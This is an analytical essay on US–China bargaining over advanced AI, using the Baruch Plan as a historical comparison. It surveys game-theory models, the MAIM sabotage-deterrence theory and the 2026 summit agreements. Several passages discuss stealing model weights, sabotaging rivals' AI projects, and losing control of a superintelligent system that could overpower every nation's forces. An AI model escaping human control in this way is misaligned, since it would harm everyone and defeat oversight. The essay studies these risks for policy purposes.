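The Soviet Union had little means of attacking the American nuclear programme. It had lost more than twenty million people in the war, and it had no bomber fleet that could destroy the programme's plants in Tennessee and Washington State. An attack after the bombing of Japan would also have come too late to prevent the United States from getting nuclear weapons. Stalin had known about the project for years by then, but he had been fighting Germany with American help.

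In September 1946 Stalin also told a British journalist that the American monopoly would not last long. He said atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war, because there were too few of them. He had reasons to sound calm whatever he believed, and his daughter recalled that he withdrew to his rooms and fell ill after Hiroshima. But he was right that the monopoly would be short, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

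The earlier bargaining example shows why a short, weak monopoly is easier for a rival to tolerate. Fighting now was worth 4 to the rival. Suppose that by waiting it gets half the prize this year, 40% in each of the next four years while the leading state is ahead, and half every year after that. Waiting is then worth about 4.7, so the rival waits. If it instead got nothing during those four years, waiting would be worth only about 3.5 and the rival would fight, even though it expected to recover. To prefer waiting, Stalin had to believe both that the American lead would end soon and that he would give up little in the meantime.

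Stalin meanwhile resisted in ways that required fewer resources. Soviet diplomats refused to look frightened, the large Soviet army in Europe partly made up for the lack of a bomb, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied American designs. The United States also gave the Soviets useful information in the Smyth Report of August 1945, a public account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication because he thought the report would help them little. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

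### Whether a better offer could have worked

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's history of American nuclear policy for the view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the American government as a single actor. Oppenheimer and his colleagues seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

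There is less dispute about Stalin. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling events he had taken part in, but the Soviet crash programme, which began ten months before Baruch spoke, supports his account. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many reasons for the talks to fail that clearer policies and better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

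The case for an earlier offer is harder to dismiss, because nobody tried one. Oppenheimer believed that Truman's handling of Potsdam had ruined the chance of cooperation. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union while it was still an ally and before the United States had a finished bomb to give up. Stimson would have begun by offering to stop making bombs, whereas Baruch left American disarmament to the end. Either approach might have reduced Soviet suspicion. But the Soviet programme already existed in 1944, Stalin distrusted foreign inspectors, and American voters opposed sharing the secret. An earlier offer would probably have had a better chance than Baruch's, but still a poor one.

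### How far the comparison with AI holds

The dispute over which side must act first would be much the same with AI. China would have to reveal its data centres and the state of its research to inspectors, while the United States could keep its advantage until later. The leading state could also overestimate its lead, as Groves did, and lose much of it through spies and its own publications. Atomic energy, like AI, promised economic benefits that made a complete ban unattractive.

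American restraint in the 1940s is weaker evidence than it might appear, because Washington could not have conquered the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. Truman's decisions don't show what a president would do if he could disarm a rival with few losses and near certainty of success. The peaceful Soviet response is also a poor guide to China's. Stalin faced a weapon that already existed and a lead that was likely to shrink, whereas China could see an American advantage coming before it was complete and might expect it to keep growing. Zaidi and Dafoe note that further nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. On the other hand, China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked throughout the American monopoly.

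Unlike AI, atomic technology was under government control from the start and had little commercial use in the 1940s, so an American president could have offered to shut down every bomb factory in the country without closing any ordinary business. A similar offer for AI would cost the economy far more. The United States and the Soviet Union also knew less about each other than the United States and China do now, and both had just come through a catastrophic war. Historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones, and this one episode could easily have turned out differently.

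Atomic weapons were also hard to hide once they had been used or tested. Everyone knew after Hiroshima that the United States had the bomb. The Modern War Institute essay reports that American and British aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and that some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it. A new AI system would leave no such physical trace, so two governments could spend months negotiating over a monopoly without agreeing on whether it had begun.

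## Whether to negotiate before or after the advantage is gained

When Baruch presented his plan, the United States already had the bomb. With AI, the United States and China could still bargain earlier, because neither has a decisive advantage. They could agree on terms while the capability is only a forecast, bargain while one of them is ahead, or leave the settlement until one has won. Each side would have different things to bargain with at each stage:

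| When they negotiate | What the leading state holds | What the rival holds | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability exists | A better chance of winning | A smaller chance of winning, and time to improve it | Chips, data centres and large training runs, if both sides admit inspectors |
| During the race | A visible lead, and goods the rival wants, such as chips | The ability to catch up, obstruct or refuse | Released models and published tests, but not secret systems |
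| After one side has won | The means to impose its terms | Whatever the winner still needs from it | Whatever the winner chooses to show |

An early agreement gives the rival the most protection, but both sides have to make it without knowing what they are giving up. If they wait until one side has the advantage, they will know more, but the rival will be less able to hold the winner to its word.

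### Agreeing before anyone has the capability

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, asked what a state should do if it had very strong evidence that a rival could probably deploy advanced AI within two years. It could accept the deployment, negotiate, or threaten the rival. Belfield thought major powers were unlikely to accept it and that threats could end in catastrophe. He concluded that an agreement before deployment might be the least bad choice.

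His agreement would have two main clauses. The first would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system until its developers could prove it was aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended. In the second, the states would agree on what the system could be used for. They could easily agree to allow medical research, but not the spreading of one country's ideology. Physics research is harder to classify, because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Even using AI to prevent global catastrophes could be contentious, since it might involve monitoring what happens inside other countries.

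Some philosophers have suggested that humanity should spend a long time considering its future once it is safe from the worst dangers, a period they call the "long reflection". Belfield called his negotiation the "short reflection" because he thought states would have to settle some of the same questions before anyone deployed the technology.

Belfield suggested several ways to check compliance. Each state could inspect the other's training data and get advance notice of large training runs. Some runs could require permission from both governments, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to unlock them. The states could also build the system together, as European countries do with the particle accelerators at CERN. He was not sure that any of this would solve the commitment problem.

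His scenario also assumes that each state knows how far the other has got. Belfield himself gave reasons to doubt this. In the late 1950s American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and in the 1970s and 1980s Western governments failed to discover a large Soviet biological weapons programme.

Ignorance about the capability could prevent an agreement even if both governments were honest. Suppose the winner of a race would get 100, the loser would get nothing, and each side would lose 5 by racing. If each side thinks it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 45 to each, so both prefer an equal split. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each wants at least 55, and together they want more than the 100 available. Governments can easily be this optimistic before a race has been decided. An American official can point to the lead in chips, and a Chinese official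 can point to cheap electricity and a huge manufacturing industry.

A danger that both sides recognised would make agreement easier. If racing lowered each side's expected payoff by 15, perhaps because of the risk of losing control of the technology, each would want only 45 and they could agree despite their optimism. Not knowing who will win can also help, because a cautious government may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. But the United States knows it is ahead, so it has less reason to want a guaranteed share than it would in an even race.

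The two governments would also have to decide what to limit. Navies in 1922 could count battleships and knew roughly what a battleship could do. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build an AI system that could disarm a nuclear state, and better methods could keep lowering the amount needed.

### Bargaining while one side is ahead

Eric Drexler, who described active shields in the 1980s, thinks a state could press its rival into an agreement that would benefit them both. In *Coercive Cooperation* he imagines that each state can either cooperate, by building defences that do not threaten the other, or seek domination. He gives these illustrative payoffs, with the leading state's first:

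| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading state cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **Leading state seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler argues that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. Without that confidence, under his numbers, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If its rival cooperates, a state gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If its rival seeks domination, the state loses 100 by cooperating and gets an average of 0 by joining the race, assuming even odds.

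Inspections could change this. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all cheating early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on even terms. Cheating on a cooperative partner would then be worth 50, well below the 95 from cooperating. A state would do better to cooperate if it thought the other side was less than about 47% likely to cheat. If it were sure the other side would cooperate, a 6% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it from cheating.

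These results depend on the figure of 95. Drexler chose it because he expects AI to make both countries so rich that conquest would add little. He admits in a footnote that the figure covers only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. Many Chinese leaders would consider Taiwan sacred territory. If cooperation were worth only 60, inspectors would need to catch more than 40% of cheating to deter a state that trusted its partner. If they caught half, a state would cooperate only if it thought the other side was less than about 17% likely to cheat.

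The value assigned to a race between two would-be dominators is just as important. If the leading state thinks it has a 97.5% chance of winning, racing is worth 95 to it, the same as cooperating. If cooperation is worth only 60, an 80% chance of winning is enough to make racing equally attractive. A growing lead could therefore make the leading state less interested in a deal just as its rival became more anxious for one. But the race might also end in disaster for everyone. With Drexler's original numbers, a state certain of beating its rival should still cooperate if racing brought more than a 2.5% chance of a disaster as bad as defeat.

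Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can justifiably count on winning. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power, and AI is speeding up its own development in directions that are hard to predict. Governments also don't know what their rivals have stolen. In 2023 investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. This is a good argument against planning on victory, but governments have often been more confident than their evidence justified.

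The pressure in Drexler's plan would come mostly from the dangers of the arms race. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, in which a state promises a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, in which it describes what it would have good reason to do anyway. The leading state could warn its rival that if the rival refused mutual security, both would have to keep arming and might be destroyed. Drexler thinks a warning is more believable and less provocative than a threat. He would also welcome similar pressure from the rival.

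He suggests that a rival that understood the offer and still refused it would show signs of hostile intent. But a frightened rival might refuse because it suspected a trick. It would see the leading state expanding its forces and restricting exports, which a state seeking domination would also do.

The rival would also have to wait for the most important part of the bargain, the defensive weapons. Drexler expects AI to deliver secure software first, then better inspection tools, then a huge increase in manufacturing, and finally defensive weapons in large numbers. The rival could check the software and try out the inspections fairly early, but the weapons would not yet exist, and it might face its greatest danger before they arrived.

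*Before parity*, an essay from the spring of 2026, recommends a smaller bargain. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, and the United States seemed to have a temporary lead in finding software flaws. The essay advises Washington against rushing to exploit this lead and against cooperating too early. Under the bargain, whenever a new model crossed an agreed threshold, the country where it was developed would give others time to strengthen their defences. China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. The United States could also let selected Chinese firms have their software tested by Anthropic's engineers using Mythos.

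China could tell whether an American company had put a model on sale during the waiting period, but not whether American intelligence agencies were using it. The tests would help Chinese firms immediately, although Beijing might not want American engineers studying the software of its largest banks. The essay argues that serious talks about controlling AI will not be possible until China has similar capabilities. If so, the two countries can make only limited deals during the race, and they may never hold serious talks if the leading state never lets its rival catch up.

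### Leaving the settlement until one side has won

The best-known American proposals would make the main offer to rivals late in the race. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build superintelligence through a government-led project and stay well ahead of China. He thought an early arms-control treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Under his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would give up its own superintelligence programme and accept safety rules. In return, it would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

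Aschenbrenner would make this offer shortly before American victory was complete, partly to stop China from making a last attempt at sabotage. China would therefore still have bargaining power when it received the offer. It would have much less by the time the United States had to keep its side of the deal, and from then on Aschenbrenner relies largely on American good faith.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries down by denying them chips and the machines to make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same bargain was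 better for them than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Chinese Communist Party would find Amodei's offer harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner promised to leave China's internal affairs alone, whereas Amodei wanted the coalition to promote democracy and hoped that AI would help dissidents under authoritarian governments. Party leaders could reasonably read Amodei's bargain as wealth for China in exchange for the end of their rule, and even a generous share of the benefits might not be enough to persuade them.

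Amodei has since changed parts of the plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he put more emphasis on limits for democracies. He thought they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. In his September 2026 essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he dropped the aim of scaling up quickly but kept the chip controls. The newer plan would therefore give China more time to negotiate, but no better terms.

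The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy in October 2024. He argued that nobody knew how to control AI that was smarter than people, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it. He thought the United States and China would both lose the race as soon as either finished it, so the United States would never reach the stage at which the strategy called for it to be generous. He wanted each country to ban uncontrollable systems for its own protection and to keep developing AI tools that people could control. The two countries could then press others to adopt the same rules.

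Amodei and Aschenbrenner could reply that a long lead gives the winner time to make its systems safe. But time spent on safety shortens the lead. If American laboratories are six to nine months ahead and stop for six months, they will have at most three months left, unless China stops too. A state that has used up most of its lead on safety cannot offer a settlement from a position of overwhelming strength. Amodei's chip controls are meant to avoid this problem by lengthening the lead. Tegmark's objection also depends on how hard AI is to control. If developers solve that problem during the race, his argument is much weaker, and China still has to worry about what the winner will do.

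### Why a winner might limit its own power

The best argument that a dominant state would negotiate comes from political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Ikenberry argued that a victorious state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. If it dominates, it has to keep suppressing resistance. If it accepts rules that limit its own power, weaker states have less to fear from it and will comply more willingly. It gives up some of what it could take immediately in return for an order that is easier to maintain and may last after its power has declined.

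The clearest example is American policy after 1945. The United States joined its allies in NATO and in economic institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. It had the most influence in these organisations, but its allies gained regular opportunities to object to its decisions and change them. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at this kind of bargain because other governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

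Such restraint could leave a dominant state better off. Suppose it could take 100 a year from the rest of the world by force, but would have to spend 40 suppressing resistance, leaving it with 60. Under rules that others accepted, it might take only 70 and spend 5 running the institutions. That would leave it with 65, so a selfish state would choose the rules.

Powerful AI could reverse this result. If automated surveillance and weapons meant that the state lost only 10 rather than 40 in suppressing resistance, domination would leave it with 90. The victors that Ikenberry studied needed more help from others. In 1815 Britain needed the armies of Austria, Prussia and Russia to keep France contained. After 1945 the United States wanted European bases, soldiers and markets for its contest with the Soviet Union. A state whose machines could do the work of foreign soldiers and workers would have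 less reason to win their cooperation.

Ikenberry's victors also expected their advantage to fade, so they wanted rules that would protect them later. A decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense would not fade, but the leading state could not be certain in advance that its own advantage would last, so a cautious government might still want some protection.

His cases also differ in how the victors treated their main opponent. The victors of 1815 soon readmitted France as a great power, while those of 1919 dictated terms to Germany. The American institutions of the 1940s reassured allies and former enemies, but they did not settle the rivalry with the Soviet Union. NATO's success is therefore better evidence about how the United States might treat Japan or Germany after an AI victory than about how it might treat China.

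A dominant United States would still need China not to build a dangerous AI system of its own. Force might achieve this, but inspections would be cheaper and more reliable if Chinese officials cooperated with them. China would have more to bargain with if its nuclear weapons still worked. Ikenberry's argument is therefore strongest for a leading state that has won a large advantage but not a strategic monopoly. Under a monopoly, China could still take part in treaties and meetings, but it could do little more than protest if it discovered a violation.

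### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started to talk during the race. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. At the May summit they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted former American officials who said Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks. Chinese negotiators presumably know this, so they have a reason to say little.

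The September summit produced the most concrete results. Shortly before it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but its fact sheet did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

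The Chinese record, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also lists the dialogue and the channel, and adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two records use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's list called it AI throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American change of name, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The name itself matters little, but if the governments can describe so simple an agreement differently, they could easily disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability.

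They also described the November meeting differently, this time on a more important subject. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It quotes Xi's more general view that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi's words could cover military AI, so Bessent may still be right, but China has not publicly accepted the promise as he described it.

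Neither government has explained how the promise would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A foreign observer could not tell whether an officer had thought about an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise would also do little to protect a rival from domination, because an American president could personally order an AI-enabled first strike without breaking it.

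The incident channel could be more useful, because it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but Bessent gave no date for opening it. In November he also said that the two governments planned to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If they came to use the same tests, they would have the common measure of capability that any larger agreement would need.

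Neither government's record covers what would happen if one country gained a decisive advantage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

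Those chips are among the most valuable things the United States could offer China during the race, but they may be losing their bargaining value. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. If China becomes less dependent on American chips, the United States will have less to trade for a Chinese promise of restraint.

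### What the companies have proposed

American companies have offered more specific limits than either government. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay might still give the company useful practice in slowing down, but it would give China almost no extra time.

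On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems could exceed human ability. The limit would rise in steps, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is closer to Belfield's idea of an agreement before deployment, although the parties would be companies and the safeguards would mainly concern human control of AI. A company could satisfy such a rule and still supply a safe, obedient and overwhelmingly powerful system to its government.

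If the limits slowed progress, though, they would also slow the power shift, giving rivals more time to adapt or negotiate. China might therefore benefit from them even if protecting it was not their purpose. It would benefit less if American export controls kept Chinese companies from catching up in the meantime.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. This gives negotiators a single figure to discuss, which they could calculate for different models on the same text.

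Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he doubted that perplexity would make a good limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. They might also respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. A model could then become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity hardly changed.

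Chinese officials could check even less than Kaplan. They could see when Anthropic released a model, but not when it began training one or whether it kept to its 14-day wait. To verify a perplexity score, they would need access to the model and some assurance that the company had no better one. American officials would need the same from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and neither government has publicly offered the other such access.

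## How rivals resist and what makes an attack more likely

A rival that cannot inspect the leading state's laboratories and does not trust its promises still has several choices short of war. It can live with the lead, copy the leader's work, try to overtake it, look for allies, or secretly damage its AI projects. China could do several of these at once. Here they are in rough order of risk, with what a government would have to believe to prefer each one:

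| Response | What the rival would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | The leading state will not gain a decisive advantage, or will not abuse it |
| Fast following | It can copy each advance in time and put it to good use |
| Espionage and distillation | It can get what the leader will not share, and getting caught will cost little |
| Crash programme | It can catch up before the lead becomes decisive |
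| Counter-alliance | Other states are equally worried and have something useful to add |
| Sabotage | The lead will soon be decisive, and secret damage can delay it without starting a war |
| Open attack | Domination is likely, an attack would work, and nothing milder would |

Patell and Guest's game includes only waiting and fighting. Adding an option that harms the rival less than war would makes war less likely. Suppose again that the rival would lose 10 from a war and 200 from domination. An attack would remove 80% of the danger of domination, while a programme of copying and theft would remove 40% of it, at a loss of 1. The rival attacks once it puts the chance of domination above about 6% if it can only attack or wait, but not until about 11% if it can also copy and steal.

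### Copying the leader's work

China could let American companies do the expensive work and then copy the results, a strategy known as fast following. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this might suit China if it expected to make better use of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the Americans. Attacking American laboratories would then hurt China, because it would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese intelligence agencies would concentrate on collecting that research instead.

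This strategy is safe only if the leader cannot gain a decisive advantage in the time it takes to copy an advance. A country that is always nine months behind can still have a strong army and a modern economy, but it has a serious problem if the leader can use those nine months to build something the follower cannot defend against.

Distillation is a cheap way to follow a leading AI developer. Although it needs no spies, it depends on access to a stronger model, which the developer can restrict or never release. The weaknesses in encryption announced in December 2026 were found with unreleased models, which Chinese companies could not have distilled through ordinary customer accounts. A rival that stole a model's weights would not need the developer to grant access and would have the whole model at once. It would still need chips to run the model, so neither method removes the American advantage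 in computing power.

American companies could try to stop the theft, but Katzke and Futerman think this would create a dilemma. If spies can still get in, rivals keep pace and the United States gains nothing by racing, but if security keeps spies out, rivals may decide that only force will work. In the example above, a rival that put the chance of domination at 10% would rather steal than attack, but it would attack if American security made theft impossible. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could deter talented researchers and would concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

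The dilemma is less severe in practice, because no security is perfect and a rival can learn a lot from published research. The United States also has other reasons to protect its models, such as keeping them from criminals. But it should not assume that better security always makes an attack less likely.

### Catching up alone or with allies

A government that doubts it can copy the leader quickly enough might start a crash programme, as Stalin did in August 1945. China would have to believe that it could overcome a large shortage of chips, either by concentrating its chips in one project or by finding methods that need less computing power. It would also have to take those chips away from ordinary businesses. A programme that looked likely to succeed would reduce China's reasons to attack, but Katzke and Futerman point out that the race would then be very close. Neither side could stop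 for safety without risking falling behind, and the United States would no longer have the comfortable lead that supporters of a race want for it.

China could also look for partners. Russia has nuclear weapons and energy but few advanced chips, so an alliance with it would do more to deter an American attack than to speed up Chinese research. China might gain more by persuading the Netherlands and Japan to relax their controls on chipmaking machines, though both are close to the United States. Any partner would also have to consider how China would use a decisive advantage if the joint effort succeeded, and could easily doubt China's promises of restraint.

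American allies could also affect China's decision. Mueller suggests that even an international AI project without China might reassure China a little if it expected the other members to restrain the United States.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is the first response on the list that directly damages the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues made it the basis of a theory of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The argument has four premises:

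1. A rival would regard a successful American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the United States controlled the system or lost control of it.
2. The rival would discover the bid in time.
3. The rival could disable the project at a cost it was willing to pay.
4. The United States, knowing this, would rather hold back than see its project wrecked or fight over it.

If all four are true and also apply to a Chinese bid, neither country will try to dominate the other through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres if nothing else worked.

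The first premise is plausible if Delaney is right that superintelligence would probably be decisive, but much less plausible if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned the other premises. One of their objections is that the theory has no clear threshold. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but an AI laboratory could move from writing software to automating most of its own research without crossing any obvious line. A rival might act early and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, or wait for certainty and act too late. The United States also could not avoid provoking an attack if it did not know what would provoke one.

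Poor intelligence makes this worse, because a rival that cannot tell what a data centre is running might miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Mazarr, who restated these objections in his essay, also doubts that the threat of sabotage is believable and thinks a world that depended on it would be unstable. These two criticisms could both be right, because the most dangerous case may be a threat that the leading state dismisses and the rival then carries out.

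The third danger is escalation, because an attack meant to be limited could look like the start of a larger one. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation he helped organise with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If experts can make that mistake in an exercise, a government could misread sabotage in a real crisis.

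Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They want governments to make clear in advance which steps could follow which, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the beginning of a general war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, to limit deaths from an attack, and making AI projects more transparent. These measures would reduce the danger of escalation, and transparency would help with poor intelligence, but the proposals would do less about the threshold. Mueller notes that a precise red line also has a drawback, because an opponent can safely go right up to it.

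Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence because a country whose AI project fails loses mainly the project, while a country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 150 to the leading state and an attempt to build it costs 10. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, an attempt still has an expected value of 5, so the leading state will try. Sabotage would have to work more than about 93% of the time to deter it. A rival could make failure worse by threatening wider damage, but this would bring back the danger of escalation.

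MAIM is therefore more useful as a warning of what a frightened rival might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. Rivals could still sabotage each other's AI projects even if the threat of sabotage deterred nobody. Mazarr would prefer that governments rely on restraint, mutual assurances and AI systems that can withstand attack.

### Why racing could be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar fears. Most calls for an American race to superintelligence assume that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then argue that they also make the race a bad idea.

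One reason is the risk of war, since a rival that shared the assumptions would have grounds to attack. Another is loss of control, because a system able to defeat the armed forces of every other great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden leap in AI needed for a decisive advantage would also leave developers little time to learn how to control the system.

The last reason is that winning would make a coup in the winner's own country much easier. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy, even if its government entered the race to protect democracy from China.

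Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs, with the leading state's first, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading state holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Leading state races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

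(Read in the usual order, the paper's own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. The version here fits the description in the paper.)

With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Inspections would not have to be very good to give it that much confidence. But the result depends on the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman set this at 0, only slightly worse than the 1 each side gets when both race, because they think a race would be disastrous anyway. If being left behind were worth −50, a state would need to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back. And if winning a one-sided race were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

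Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a government might still choose to race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it, even though doing so risks everyone's survival. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement to reduce the chance that China builds it.

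They think inspectors could check such an agreement because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would stand out from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic about AI in general. They say it is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to check an agreement would also see industrial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier for governments to accept because inspecting a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

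Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general and make an exception only for superintelligence projects. That exception looks weaker in late 2026 because the companies training the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary customers.

Other researchers disagree about which game the two countries are playing. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines how each country might press ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. The researchers disagree mostly about how much a country would gain by winning and how much both might lose by racing, which no mathematical model can settle.

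*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows how much the answer changes with these assumptions. Root began with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth but the equilibrium was mutual sabotage. He then added "wonder weapons" that might follow an AI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first, and each addition made the competition more intense and less stable.

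Repetition usually helps cooperation because a player who cheats today can expect punishment later, but a state that thinks the race is almost over has little reason to fear punishment or care about its reputation. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Root's, that mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state and mutual sabotage is worth 1. A state that sabotages a restrained partner gets 5 that year and mutual sabotage from then on. If both states value next year at 0.9 of this year, restraint is worth 30 in total and sabotage 14. If each year also brings a 50% chance of a breakthrough that ends the contest, restraint is worth about 5.5 and sabotage about 5.8, so sabotage becomes the better choice.

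Root also considered dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control, and the spread of dangerous systems to others. He found that these could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation, or keeping such systems out of other hands, which would be a narrower agreement than one to stop racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to build their own.

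### What leaders would have to believe

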